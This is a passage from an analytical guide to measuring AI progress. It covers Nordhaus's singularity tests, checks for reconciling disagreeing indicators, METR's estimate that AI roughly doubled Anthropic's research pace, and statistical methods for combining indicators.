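Flat productivity fits this account, but it would also fit an AI that was not very useful. If firms are in the dip of the J-curve, they should also be spending more on training, consultants and new processes, and the firms that started earliest should already be pulling ahead. If neither happens for several years, delay is no longer a good explanation for flat productivity.

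### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus tried to interpret many such statistics together in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He defines the singularity as a boundary after which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate without limit. Whether an economy can cross it depends on how easily information can replace conventional goods and labour. If people need those as much as ever, they will limit growth however cheap computing gets.

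Nordhaus predicted how an economy approaching an economic singularity would change and checked each prediction against data. On the demand side, households should spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest. On the supply side, capital should take a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Capital per unit of output should rise, and productivity and wages should grow faster.

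Bontadini and colleagues use a related formula for AI that shows why income shares are informative:

ln(AI capital's income ÷ labour's income) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage ÷ rental price of AI)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with AI when AI gets cheaper. Suppose the price of AI falls tenfold relative to wages. With σ = 1.5, AI's income relative to labour's grows 3.2-fold. With σ = 0.5, it shrinks by the same factor, because firms buy more AI but not enough to make up for the lower price. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from falling prices alone that AI is taking over the economy, and also has to check whether AI's share of income is rising.

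Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. The fastest-improving goods were not gaining a larger share of spending, and productivity growth was not accelerating. A few indicators, such as capital's share of income, moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that the singularity would still be many decades away. Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

Those data predate ChatGPT, so the conclusion does not carry over to 2026, but an analyst can rerun the tests. Productivity growth of 2.1% would still count against an approaching singularity. The signs are stronger in the information sector. Bontadini and colleagues find that industries producing software make up only about 6% of the US nonfarm economy but account for more than 40% of the speed-up in total factor productivity growth since 2017. However, this gain is still among software producers, and Nordhaus's singularity requires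 it to spread to the rest of the economy.

The tests' main strength is that Nordhaus derived them from a single model, which fixed the direction that would count as evidence before anyone looked at the numbers. Their weakness is that nearly all of them depend on national accounts. Recording cloud AI as a running cost can distort capital's share, the amount of capital and measured productivity together, so several negative results may be less independent than they seem. All the tests also lag, so an economy could fail most of them for years after the AI that would eventually make it pass existed.

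## Finding out why the indicators disagree

In the year to late 2026, AI time horizons grew about tenfold, Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold and US output per hour grew 2.1%. Six checks can show whether such figures conflict and why. Their order matters because the early ones take little effort and often make the gap disappear. The later ones need estimates of error, which mean little until the figures are comparable.

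### Six checks

An analyst should first ask whether the two indicators measure the same quantity. If both figures could be exactly right at once, they measure different quantities, and the analyst needs a formula to convert one into the other or should report them separately. For example, Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents, but that does not make their research eight times as fast. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculates that under standard economic models, the eightfold rise implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as compact as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. If AI wrote twice as many lines for the same feature, the rise would be fourfold after adjusting for length.

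The figures should also cover the same companies, models and dates. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company has sales of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has sales of 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The analyst should recompute both series for the companies and dates they share. If the gap closes, the difference in coverage explained it, and the analyst has to decide which group the forecast is about.

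Units come next. Dollars and hours can be turned into yearly growth factors, but ECI cannot, because its zero is arbitrary. A rise from 150 to 165 looks like 10% growth. If Epoch AI had set the whole scale 100 points lower, the same rise would look like 30%. Only the gain in points per year is meaningful. Every indicator does have a change of pace, which is the recent pace divided by the earlier one. For ECI it is a ratio of yearly gains, and for dollars and hours it is

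change of pace = ln(recent growth factor) ÷ ln(earlier growth factor)

Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow tenfold a year, so their change of pace is ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1. The four largest hyperscalers raised capital spending by 66% in 2025 and plan to raise it by 75% in 2026, a change of pace of 1.1. Removing the rise in memory prices, using SemiAnalysis's estimate of memory's share, cuts the 2026 growth to 37–44% and the change of pace to 0.6–0.7. Correcting 2025 as well would raise the change of pace a little. In current dollars, spending and capability both seem to speed up. In real terms, purchases slow down while capability speeds up, so adjusting for prices can reveal a disagreement between indicators as well as resolve one.

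If a gap remains, the analyst should shift the slower series back by its usual delay and compare again. The analyst should choose the delay beforehand, because any two rising curves will match at some delay. A shared turning point is much better evidence than two smooth trends that line up. If the shift closes the gap, the analyst can use the faster series to predict when the slower one will change. For example, if employment follows capability by two years, the benchmark speed-up of 2024 should show in the job figures from late 2026. If no effect has appeared well after that, the delay was not the explanation.

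To check whether bias explains the gap between two indicators, the analyst moves each figure as far toward the other as its known bias allows. If the two still don't meet, known bias doesn't fully explain the gap. METR's trial of AI-assisted developers gives estimates that are too low, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls it an unreliable signal. Staff surveys tend to give estimates that are too high. METR (2026) concluded that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". When two indicators have opposite biases, as here, the analyst can use them as a lower and an upper bound.

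The last check compares the gap with its margin of error. If two independent estimates have margins a and b, the margin on their difference is √(a² + b²). Growth rates of 40% and 60%, each with a margin of 10 points, differ by 20 points with a margin of 14, so the gap is probably real even though the two intervals touch. Growth rates of 40% and 50% with the same margins are consistent. If the estimates share data, some of their errors cancel in the difference, and the formula overstates the margin. When the gap is smaller than its margin, the analyst needs more readings rather than an explanation. A gap that survives all six checks usually means that two kinds of ability are improving at different rates, and the analyst should keep the two estimates separate.

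The table gives typical delays, counted from the date when a capability first exists, with the usual biases and corrections.

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | Direction of bias | Usual correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending | Future computing power | Leads by about 7 months after payment, 2 years for new buildings | High when equipment prices rise | Remove price changes; adjust for AI's share |
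| Hiring by AI developers | Research effort | Leads by about a year | Adverts high from repeats and empty postings, low from private recruitment | Count new adverts or payrolls |
| Patents | Inventions worth the fees | 18 months or more from filing to publication | High from campaigns and subsidies, low from secrecy | Date by filing; count families published in several countries |
| Papers | Research that people write up | Weeks to months after the research | High since AI made writing cheap | Count authors; judge a random sample |
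| ECI | General test performance | None for released models, months for unreleased ones | High for work that is hard to check | Fresh questions; equal budgets |
| Time horizon | Length of checkable tasks | As for ECI | Level off by up to 2.3 times either way; growth more reliable | Compare growth on one set of tasks |
| Price at fixed performance | Cost of an existing ability | Months to over a year | Fall too fast when margins shrink, too slow when chip rents rise | Price whole tasks; divide out margins and rents |
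| Revenue | What customers pay | Months | High from partner sales, low from chip shortages | One accounting method; add up the companies |
| Reported uplift | Staff's impression of their speed | Weeks | High | Ask about value; ask the same people again |
| Trials of uplift | Time per task | Months | Low, because keen users stay away | Treat as a lower bound |
| Merged code | One step of the job | Weeks | High | Count finished features that people use |
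| Jobs in exposed occupations | Demand for workers | Up to about 3 years | Either way, from interest rates, over-hiring and education | Compare groups within the same firms |
| Output per hour | Finished output of the economy | Several years | Low while firms reorganise | Add hidden investment |
| Long-term interest rates | Investors' expectations | Lead, if investors are right | Either way, from other news | Rely on low rates more than high ones |

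### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic is a good case for these checks because it contains several estimates that seem to conflict. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave them metrics from two stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of AI speed-ups, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

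According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so the models' scores come from Anthropic. METR took no payment for the study, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR is a nonprofit that depends on donations.

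The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

That interval leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. Brinsa explains that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Across that range, a year now brings between 13 months and almost three years of progress at the former rate.

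The estimate also depends on which models it includes. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. Mowshowitz reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. The two figures fail the second check because they cover different models, and METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later change look bigger than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their inflated scores could then make the industry's earlier progress look faster than it was, hiding part of the acceleration.

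If the recent pace is 29 points a year in both fits, a factor of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year and a factor of 1.4 implies about 21. The readings therefore differ on the older data, and new tests of old models could help decide between them. If the first reading is right, retesting Anthropic's mid-2025 models with better tools and larger budgets should raise their scores. If the second is right, other developers' models from that time should lose more points than Anthropic's on fresh questions. Mercor's extension of GDPval fits the second reading, because Fable 5 went from last of five models on the public questions to first on the new ones. But Mercor tested models from 2026, and the earlier pace depends on older models.

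Noise could also account for much of the gap. The natural logarithms of 1.9 and 1.4 differ by 0.31, which is also about the margin of error on the first. If the second had the same margin and were independent, the margin on the difference would be 0.44. The two estimates share Anthropic's models, so the real margin is probably smaller, and the gap is close to the largest that chance could produce.

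### How much of the speed-up AI explains

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would be moving at about 2 times its former pace with AI and 1.2 times without it.

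METR calls the 80% a guess, and much of the evidence for it is private. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus on AI's share.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. This is compatible with a doubled pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains from better algorithms. If growth in training computation supplied a share c of past progress and has not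 changed, doubling the total pace means that algorithms have to improve k times as fast as before, where

k = (2 − c)/(1 − c)

That gives 2.5 if c is a third and 3 if c is a half, matching Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because nobody knows the exact speed-up or AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, the uplift to that work has to be k squared, or 4–9x. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly 10x, close to the 12x in the polls. The match is limited evidence because the estimate depends heavily on the equal weights. The required uplift would be only 3–5x if researchers' work had a weight of 0.7, but 10–39x if it had a weight of 0.3. METR also treated the polls, in which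 staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

Comparing developers suggests a different explanation. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had one similar speed-up in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, and coding agents had little to do with the speed-up. In that case, Anthropic should continue at its new pace without speeding up much further. If coding agents are the cause, the pace should keep rising as they improve, and other developers with good agents should speed up at around the same time. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with part of this argument, but not with the claim that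 those factors still explain most of the speed-up a year later.

dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with other trend lines. A one-off jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the first Mythos model raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. This is a smaller speed-up than METR's for most of the year, but nearer to METR's estimate for October.

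### What the redactions mean for outsiders

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence because the information could help other developers speed up.

This probably weakens the 80% estimate more than the 1.9. Details of how Anthropic improves its models are the best evidence of what caused the speed-up, but they would also be the most useful to its rivals. Outsiders can refit the published scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI. They have to treat the 80% as the opinion of well-informed experts, and METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even seeing the evidence might not have settled the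 question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic also has conflicting incentives. It was preparing to sell shares, so a finding of rapid progress could help it, but the same finding brings it closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

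In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With errors as large as those above, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2, so the public wording suggested more precision than the evidence allowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

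### Strong tests and weak productivity

The same checks explain much of the gap between capability and output per hour. Time horizons and productivity measure different quantities, so both figures can be right. Tests cover the newest models, while productivity reflects the tools firms have adopted over several years. Even under generous assumptions about AI companies' customers, the net gain so far is about 0.5% of US output, too little to distinguish from everything else that moves productivity. Flat productivity therefore can't show whether AI's effect is late, blocked or smaller than the tests suggest. Those three explanations lead to different predictions for 2027 and 2028.

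Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's J-curve is the main argument for slow adoption. If they are right, productivity could rise even if models stopped improving.

The argument that tests overstate what models can do rests mainly on Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company tasks, and it is stronger where firms need reliable results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 90% horizon is much shorter than the usual 50% horizon. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to 3 hours at 90% and about 16 minutes at 99%. A firm that needs a payroll run to be right 99 times out of 100 may therefore get little from a model with a long 50% horizon.

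Nordhaus's growth model and the limits on human attention that Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic both support the third explanation, that the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from the tasks it can. If AI takes over 30% of the hours in a job and does them 10 times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast. Doing the same tasks 100 times as fast raises that only to 1.42. But if AI takes over 60% of the hours and does them 10 times as fast, the job goes 2.17 times as fast. Under this explanation, an analyst should watch how many steps AI can take over, because better scores on steps it already does add very little to the speed of the whole job.

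| Explanation | Argued by | Prediction for 2027 and 2028 | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow adoption | Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson | Firms that started early pull ahead; spending on training and redesign rises | Early adopters gain nothing over similar firms by the end of 2028 |
| Tests flatter models | Naam | Scores rise much faster than success at real work; customers cut back after trials | Success on messy company requests catches up with the tests |
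| Bottlenecks in other tasks | Nordhaus; Wilmers and colleagues | Automated steps get much faster but whole projects don't; more staff time goes into checking and deciding | Whole projects speed up nearly as much as their automated steps |

Tests can overstate what AI can do while firms use it for only some suitable tasks and other steps in production limit the gains. Suppose tests suggest that AI can do tasks that fill 40% of working hours, but the real figure is 25%. Firms use it for a fifth of that 25%, and it halves the time those tasks take, which saves 2.5% of all working hours. If other steps let firms turn only 40% of the saved time into output, production rises by 1%. A firm that sees only the 1% rise cannot tell which factor is holding it back.

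When AI does well on tests but economy-wide gains are weak, two comparisons can help show why. An analyst should first compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that did not. If the early adopters are pulling ahead, slow adoption explains much of the weakness. If they are not, the analyst should compare how long the tasks they gave to AI take now, including the time people spend checking the results, with how long they took before. If those tasks now take much less time, the bottleneck is elsewhere in the firm. If they take about as long as before, the tests overstated what AI could do on them.

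The evidence so far is strongest for bottlenecks, at least in software, where coding agents have produced more code without more finished products. Overrated tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index. Counts of discoveries can offer another check, because they don't depend on benchmarks or on how quickly most firms reorganise. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such counts need the same care as counts of papers, because AI can also make small discoveries easier to find and report.

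## Combining the indicators

Combining indicators makes sense only if they bear on the same quantity, and only after the analyst has corrected them and converted them to the same unit. The change of pace is a convenient unit because every indicator can be expressed this way. A reading of 1.5 means capability is improving 1.5 times as fast as on the old trend.

Most of the methods below use the same example, which has four readings. The first, 1.9, is METR's estimate for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for it, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.16 in natural logarithms. The other three readings and their errors are invented, so the results illustrate the methods and are not estimates of how fast AI is improving.

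| Indicator | Pace relative to the old trend | Natural log of the pace | Standard error in logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark scores | 1.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Price at fixed performance | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Real spending on chips | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Averaging the logs of the factors is better than averaging the factors themselves, because readings of 2 and 0.5 should cancel out. Their ordinary average is 1.25, but their logs average to zero, which corresponds to a pace of 1.

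### Equal weights

The simplest method is to average the logs of the readings and convert the result back to a factor. For the four readings, this gives 1.26.

Averages of this kind have a long record in forecasting. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the correct figure. In the M-competition, a forecasting contest with 1,001 data series, the simple average did better than the individual methods that went into it. In M4, a successor held almost forty years later, a simple average came third on the yearly series.

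Averaging works best when some readings are too high and others too low, so their errors cancel. If the true pace in the example were 1.4, the benchmark reading would be too high and the other three too low, and the average of 1.26 would be closer to the truth than any single reading. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on both sides of the truth, because forecasters use similar methods and information.

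Equal weights fail when the set includes an indicator that has little to do with the target. If an analyst adds a patent count with a reading of 0.6, which is low because a filing campaign has just ended, the average falls from 1.26 to 1.09. The median is more robust, falling only from 1.15 to 1.10, but it ignores how far the other readings are from the middle. The median would be the same if the benchmark reading had been 5 instead of 1.9.

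### What counts as one reading

Even an equal-weight average depends on how the analyst groups the readings. The AI Futures Project faced this problem when it graded *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of how AI might progress through 2027, with many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario's speed and 50% means that it was half as fast.

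Averaging over the predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first, then across categories, gave 58–66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose roughly 65% as their headline figure. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. These predictions raise the average more when each prediction counts equally than when each category does. Hypothetically, if the seven computing predictions were at 100% and the other eight, in three categories, were at 60%, the average would be 79% by prediction and 70% by category.

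Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because they are mainly unsure how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capability directly. That is sensible for their purpose, but an analyst who wanted to know whether the data-centre boom was on schedule would want to give the computing predictions the most weight.

Some of the individual grades also depended on judgement:

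- **Coding scores.** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Time horizons.** METR's horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had originally published, which contained an error.
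- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Uplift.** This was behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of what uplift was in early 2025, when the scenario begins.

By July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the headline figure from 65% to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging, and kept 75% as a working figure. They had also changed the set of predictions, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions and grading public and internal uplift separately. Dropping the slow coding scores would by itself raise the average, while dropping computing predictions that were on schedule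 would lower it. To find out whether progress sped up between the two gradings, an analyst has to compare the predictions that appear in both.

An average can also hide a category that is about to change. In August, uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research, was far behind the other categories. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that uplift is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right. Readers could not have predicted this from the 75% figure for overall pace. Analysts should therefore publish the separate readings next to any average.

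### Weights by precision

When some readings are much noisier than others, equal weights waste information. The economists Bates and Granger proposed in 1969 that each forecast should have a weight in inverse proportion to its past squared errors. For indicators with known standard errors σ, the weight of indicator i is

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²)

A reading with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. The standard error of the combined log is one divided by the square root of the sum in the second pair of brackets. In the example, benchmark scores get 51% of the weight, chip spending 33%, prices 11% and revenue 5%. The combined pace is 1.46, with a 95% interval of 1.17 to 1.83.

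This method needs reliable error sizes, which are hard to get for AI progress. Economists who forecast growth or unemployment learn the true figure a few months later, so they can check how accurate each method has been. Nobody observes the true pace of AI progress, so analysts have to use the standard errors from each indicator's own statistics, which mostly measure noise and leave out bias.

METR's interval for Anthropic has this weakness. METR's alternative estimates span a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9. Treating that range as a confidence interval, though it isn't one, gives a rough idea of the effect. The benchmark reading's standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.25, its weight falls from 51% to 31%, and the combined pace drops from 1.46 to 1.31, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.71. When an indicator's makers understate its error, the combined result moves too far towards that indicator and looks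 more certain than it should.

### Allowing for unknown bias

Random-effects methods, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, deal with part of this problem. They assume that each reading contains noise of a known size and also a bias of its own:

yᵢ = μ + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the reading in logs, μ is the true value, bᵢ is the bias of that indicator and eᵢ is its noise. Nobody knows the individual biases, but the disagreement among the readings gives an estimate of their typical size, τ. The calculation has four steps:

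1. Find the precision-weighted average m, using vᵢ = 1/σᵢ² as the unscaled weights. In the example m is 0.38, the log of 1.46.
2. Measure the disagreement with Q = Σvᵢ(yᵢ − m)². Here Q is 5.6. If the readings contained only noise, Q would average n − 1, which is 3.
3. Turn the excess into a variance: τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) ÷ (Σvᵢ − Σvᵢ²/Σvᵢ) = 2.6/46.9 = 0.055. If Q is below n − 1, set τ² to zero.
4. Average the readings again with weights proportional to 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

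τ² is 0.055, so τ is about 0.24 and a typical indicator is off by a factor of about 1.27 even without noise. The new weights give a pace of 1.37.

| | Equal weights | Precision weights | Random effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark scores | 25% | 51% | 39% |
| Price at fixed performance | 25% | 11% | 18% |
| Real spending on chips | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| Revenue | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Combined pace | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
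| 95% interval | 0.91–1.74 | 1.17–1.83 | 0.97–1.94 |

The random-effects interval is wider than the precision-weighted interval but more trustworthy. The precision-weighted interval is correct only if none of the four indicators is biased, and all four have known sources of bias: tuning to tests, shrinking margins, memory prices and chip shortages. If it were correct, its lower end of 1.17 would justify saying that progress has almost certainly sped up. The random-effects interval includes 1, so the four readings together do not quite establish a speed-up.

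These reasons support allowing for bias more strongly than the disagreement in the data does. Noise alone would produce a Q of 5.6 or more about 13% of the time, so an analyst who knew nothing about the indicators could reasonably ignore the possibility of bias.

Four readings also give a poor estimate of τ. If the true τ were twice the estimate, the combined pace would be 1.31, with an interval of 0.76 to 2.26. The method assumes that biases scatter around zero, so it fails when they are all in the same direction. If all four indicators overstate the pace by 30%, they will agree, the estimate of τ will be zero, and the interval will be narrow and too high.

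### Shared errors

Indicators that draw on the same data or make the same assumption have correlated errors. If n indicators each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the n errors, which is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n². The variance of the average is σ²/n when ρ = 0, which is the usual rule for independent readings, and stays at σ² when ρ = 1, however many indicators there are.

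Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent readings that would be equally informative, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Five indicators with ρ = 0.6 are as informative as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent readings.

| Number of indicators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

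The bottom row gives 1/ρ, the maximum number of independent indicators that any number of such correlated indicators can match. With ρ = 0.6, going from five indicators to twenty adds almost no information, and adding one indicator whose errors are unrelated to the others' would help far more.

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the indicators' errors, not between the indicators. ECI, revenue and capital spending have all risen for years, so the raw series would be highly correlated even if their errors were uncorrelated. An analyst can estimate ρ by splitting each error into a shared part and a separate part. Suppose three indices of test performance all rely on tasks that a computer can check. This might push all three up or down together by about 0.20 in logs, and each index also has its own error of 0.16. The correlation is then 0.20²/(0.20² + 0.16²) = 0.61. Averaging more such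 indices shrinks the separate part but leaves the shared error at 0.20.

If the analyst knows all the variances and correlations, there is a best set of weights, which Wang and colleagues give in matrix form. For two indicators, the weight of the first is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

For the benchmark reading (1.9, error 0.16) and the price reading (1.2, error 0.35), this method gives the benchmark 92% of the weight when ρ = 0.3, and the combined pace is 1.83. When ρ = 0.6, the benchmark gets 110%, the price reading gets −10%, and the combined pace is 1.99, higher than both readings.

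The estimate is higher than both readings because the analyst assumes their errors tend to go the same way. If the noisier price reading comes out much lower than the benchmark, its error was probably well below zero. The benchmark's error was then probably a little below zero too, so the truth is probably above 1.9. This conclusion depends on ρ, which the analyst has guessed. In this example, the price reading's weight turns negative only when ρ exceeds 0.46.

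Estimating the correlations from data seldom helps. Ten indicators have 10 variances and 45 correlations, but quarterly readings since the start of 2023 give an analyst only about 15 observations of each indicator. Wang and colleagues report that in two large comparisons, from 1974 and 1983, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to estimate them.

A cruder approach that often works better is to sort the indicators into families with the same main source of error, average within each family, and then combine the families. If three test indices are each 1.9, and the price and spending indicators are 1.2 and 1.1, the geometric mean of all five is 1.55 and the geometric mean of the three families is 1.36. Lifland and Kokotajlo made the same correction by averaging over categories. The correction fails when the families also share an error, for instance if falling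 margins make AI look cheaper and also bring in more revenue.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists expected that weights estimated from past errors would beat equal weights, and often found the opposite. In 2004, Stock and Watson compared many ways of combining forecasts of output growth. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that combinations could do well against single models, and that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data. They called this the forecast combination puzzle, which they defined as "the repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods" (quoted in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2015).

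Equal weights can do better than estimated weights, mainly because the estimates have errors. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1.0 and 1.2. The best weight on the first is 0.545, which gives a combined variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.550, less than 1% worse. Suppose an analyst estimates the best weight from a short record and typically misses it by 0.15. Each miss of size d adds 2.2 × d² to the variance, so the average variance is about 0.595, or 8% worse than equal weights. Estimating the weight is better than using equal weights only if the typical miss is below about 0.045, which requires a long record.

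Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that if the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can improve accuracy only slightly, and the noise it adds easily outweighs the gain. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) adds that treating the weights as random rather than fixed makes the combination biased, even when the original forecasts are unbiased. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), two sets of weights must be surprisingly far apart before the difference in their accuracy is meaningful, because errors in the forecasting models can outweigh it.

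Changes in the economy are another explanation. If a method did well for ten years because of conditions that have ended, weights fitted to those years favour the wrong method. Weights fitted only to recent data adapt faster but are noisier, because they rest on fewer observations. AI indicators are especially exposed to such changes. Weights fitted before 2024 would reflect a period without reasoning models, and arXiv's cap on submissions changed what a count of papers means from one month to the next.

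The economic evidence supports equal weights only for forecasts that are already reasonably good. Elliott and Liao (2025) calculate that, in realistic cases, the best possible weights sometimes improve only slightly on equal weights. Where the improvement is large, they find that the best approach is to discard some forecasts and average the rest. Economists usually combine models that all predict the same number, whereas AI indicators range from test scores to patent filings. Dropping indicators with little bearing on the target matters more than fine-tuning the weights of the others.

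A compromise, called shrinkage, is to start from equal weights and move part of the way towards the weights estimated from the data. In the example, going halfway from equal weights to precision weights gives a pace of 1.36, almost the same as the random-effects estimate. The two are close because adding τ² to every variance also makes the weights more equal.

### One hidden variable behind all the indicators

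The methods so far combine readings for one period. An analyst who follows many indicators for years can instead treat capability as a hidden quantity that drives all of them. Economists call this a dynamic factor model. ECI already works this way for test scores, and the same idea extends to prices and revenue. A basic version has three equations:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + gₜ

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + uₜ

yᵢ,ₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ · xₜ₋ₗ₍ᵢ₎ + eᵢ,ₜ

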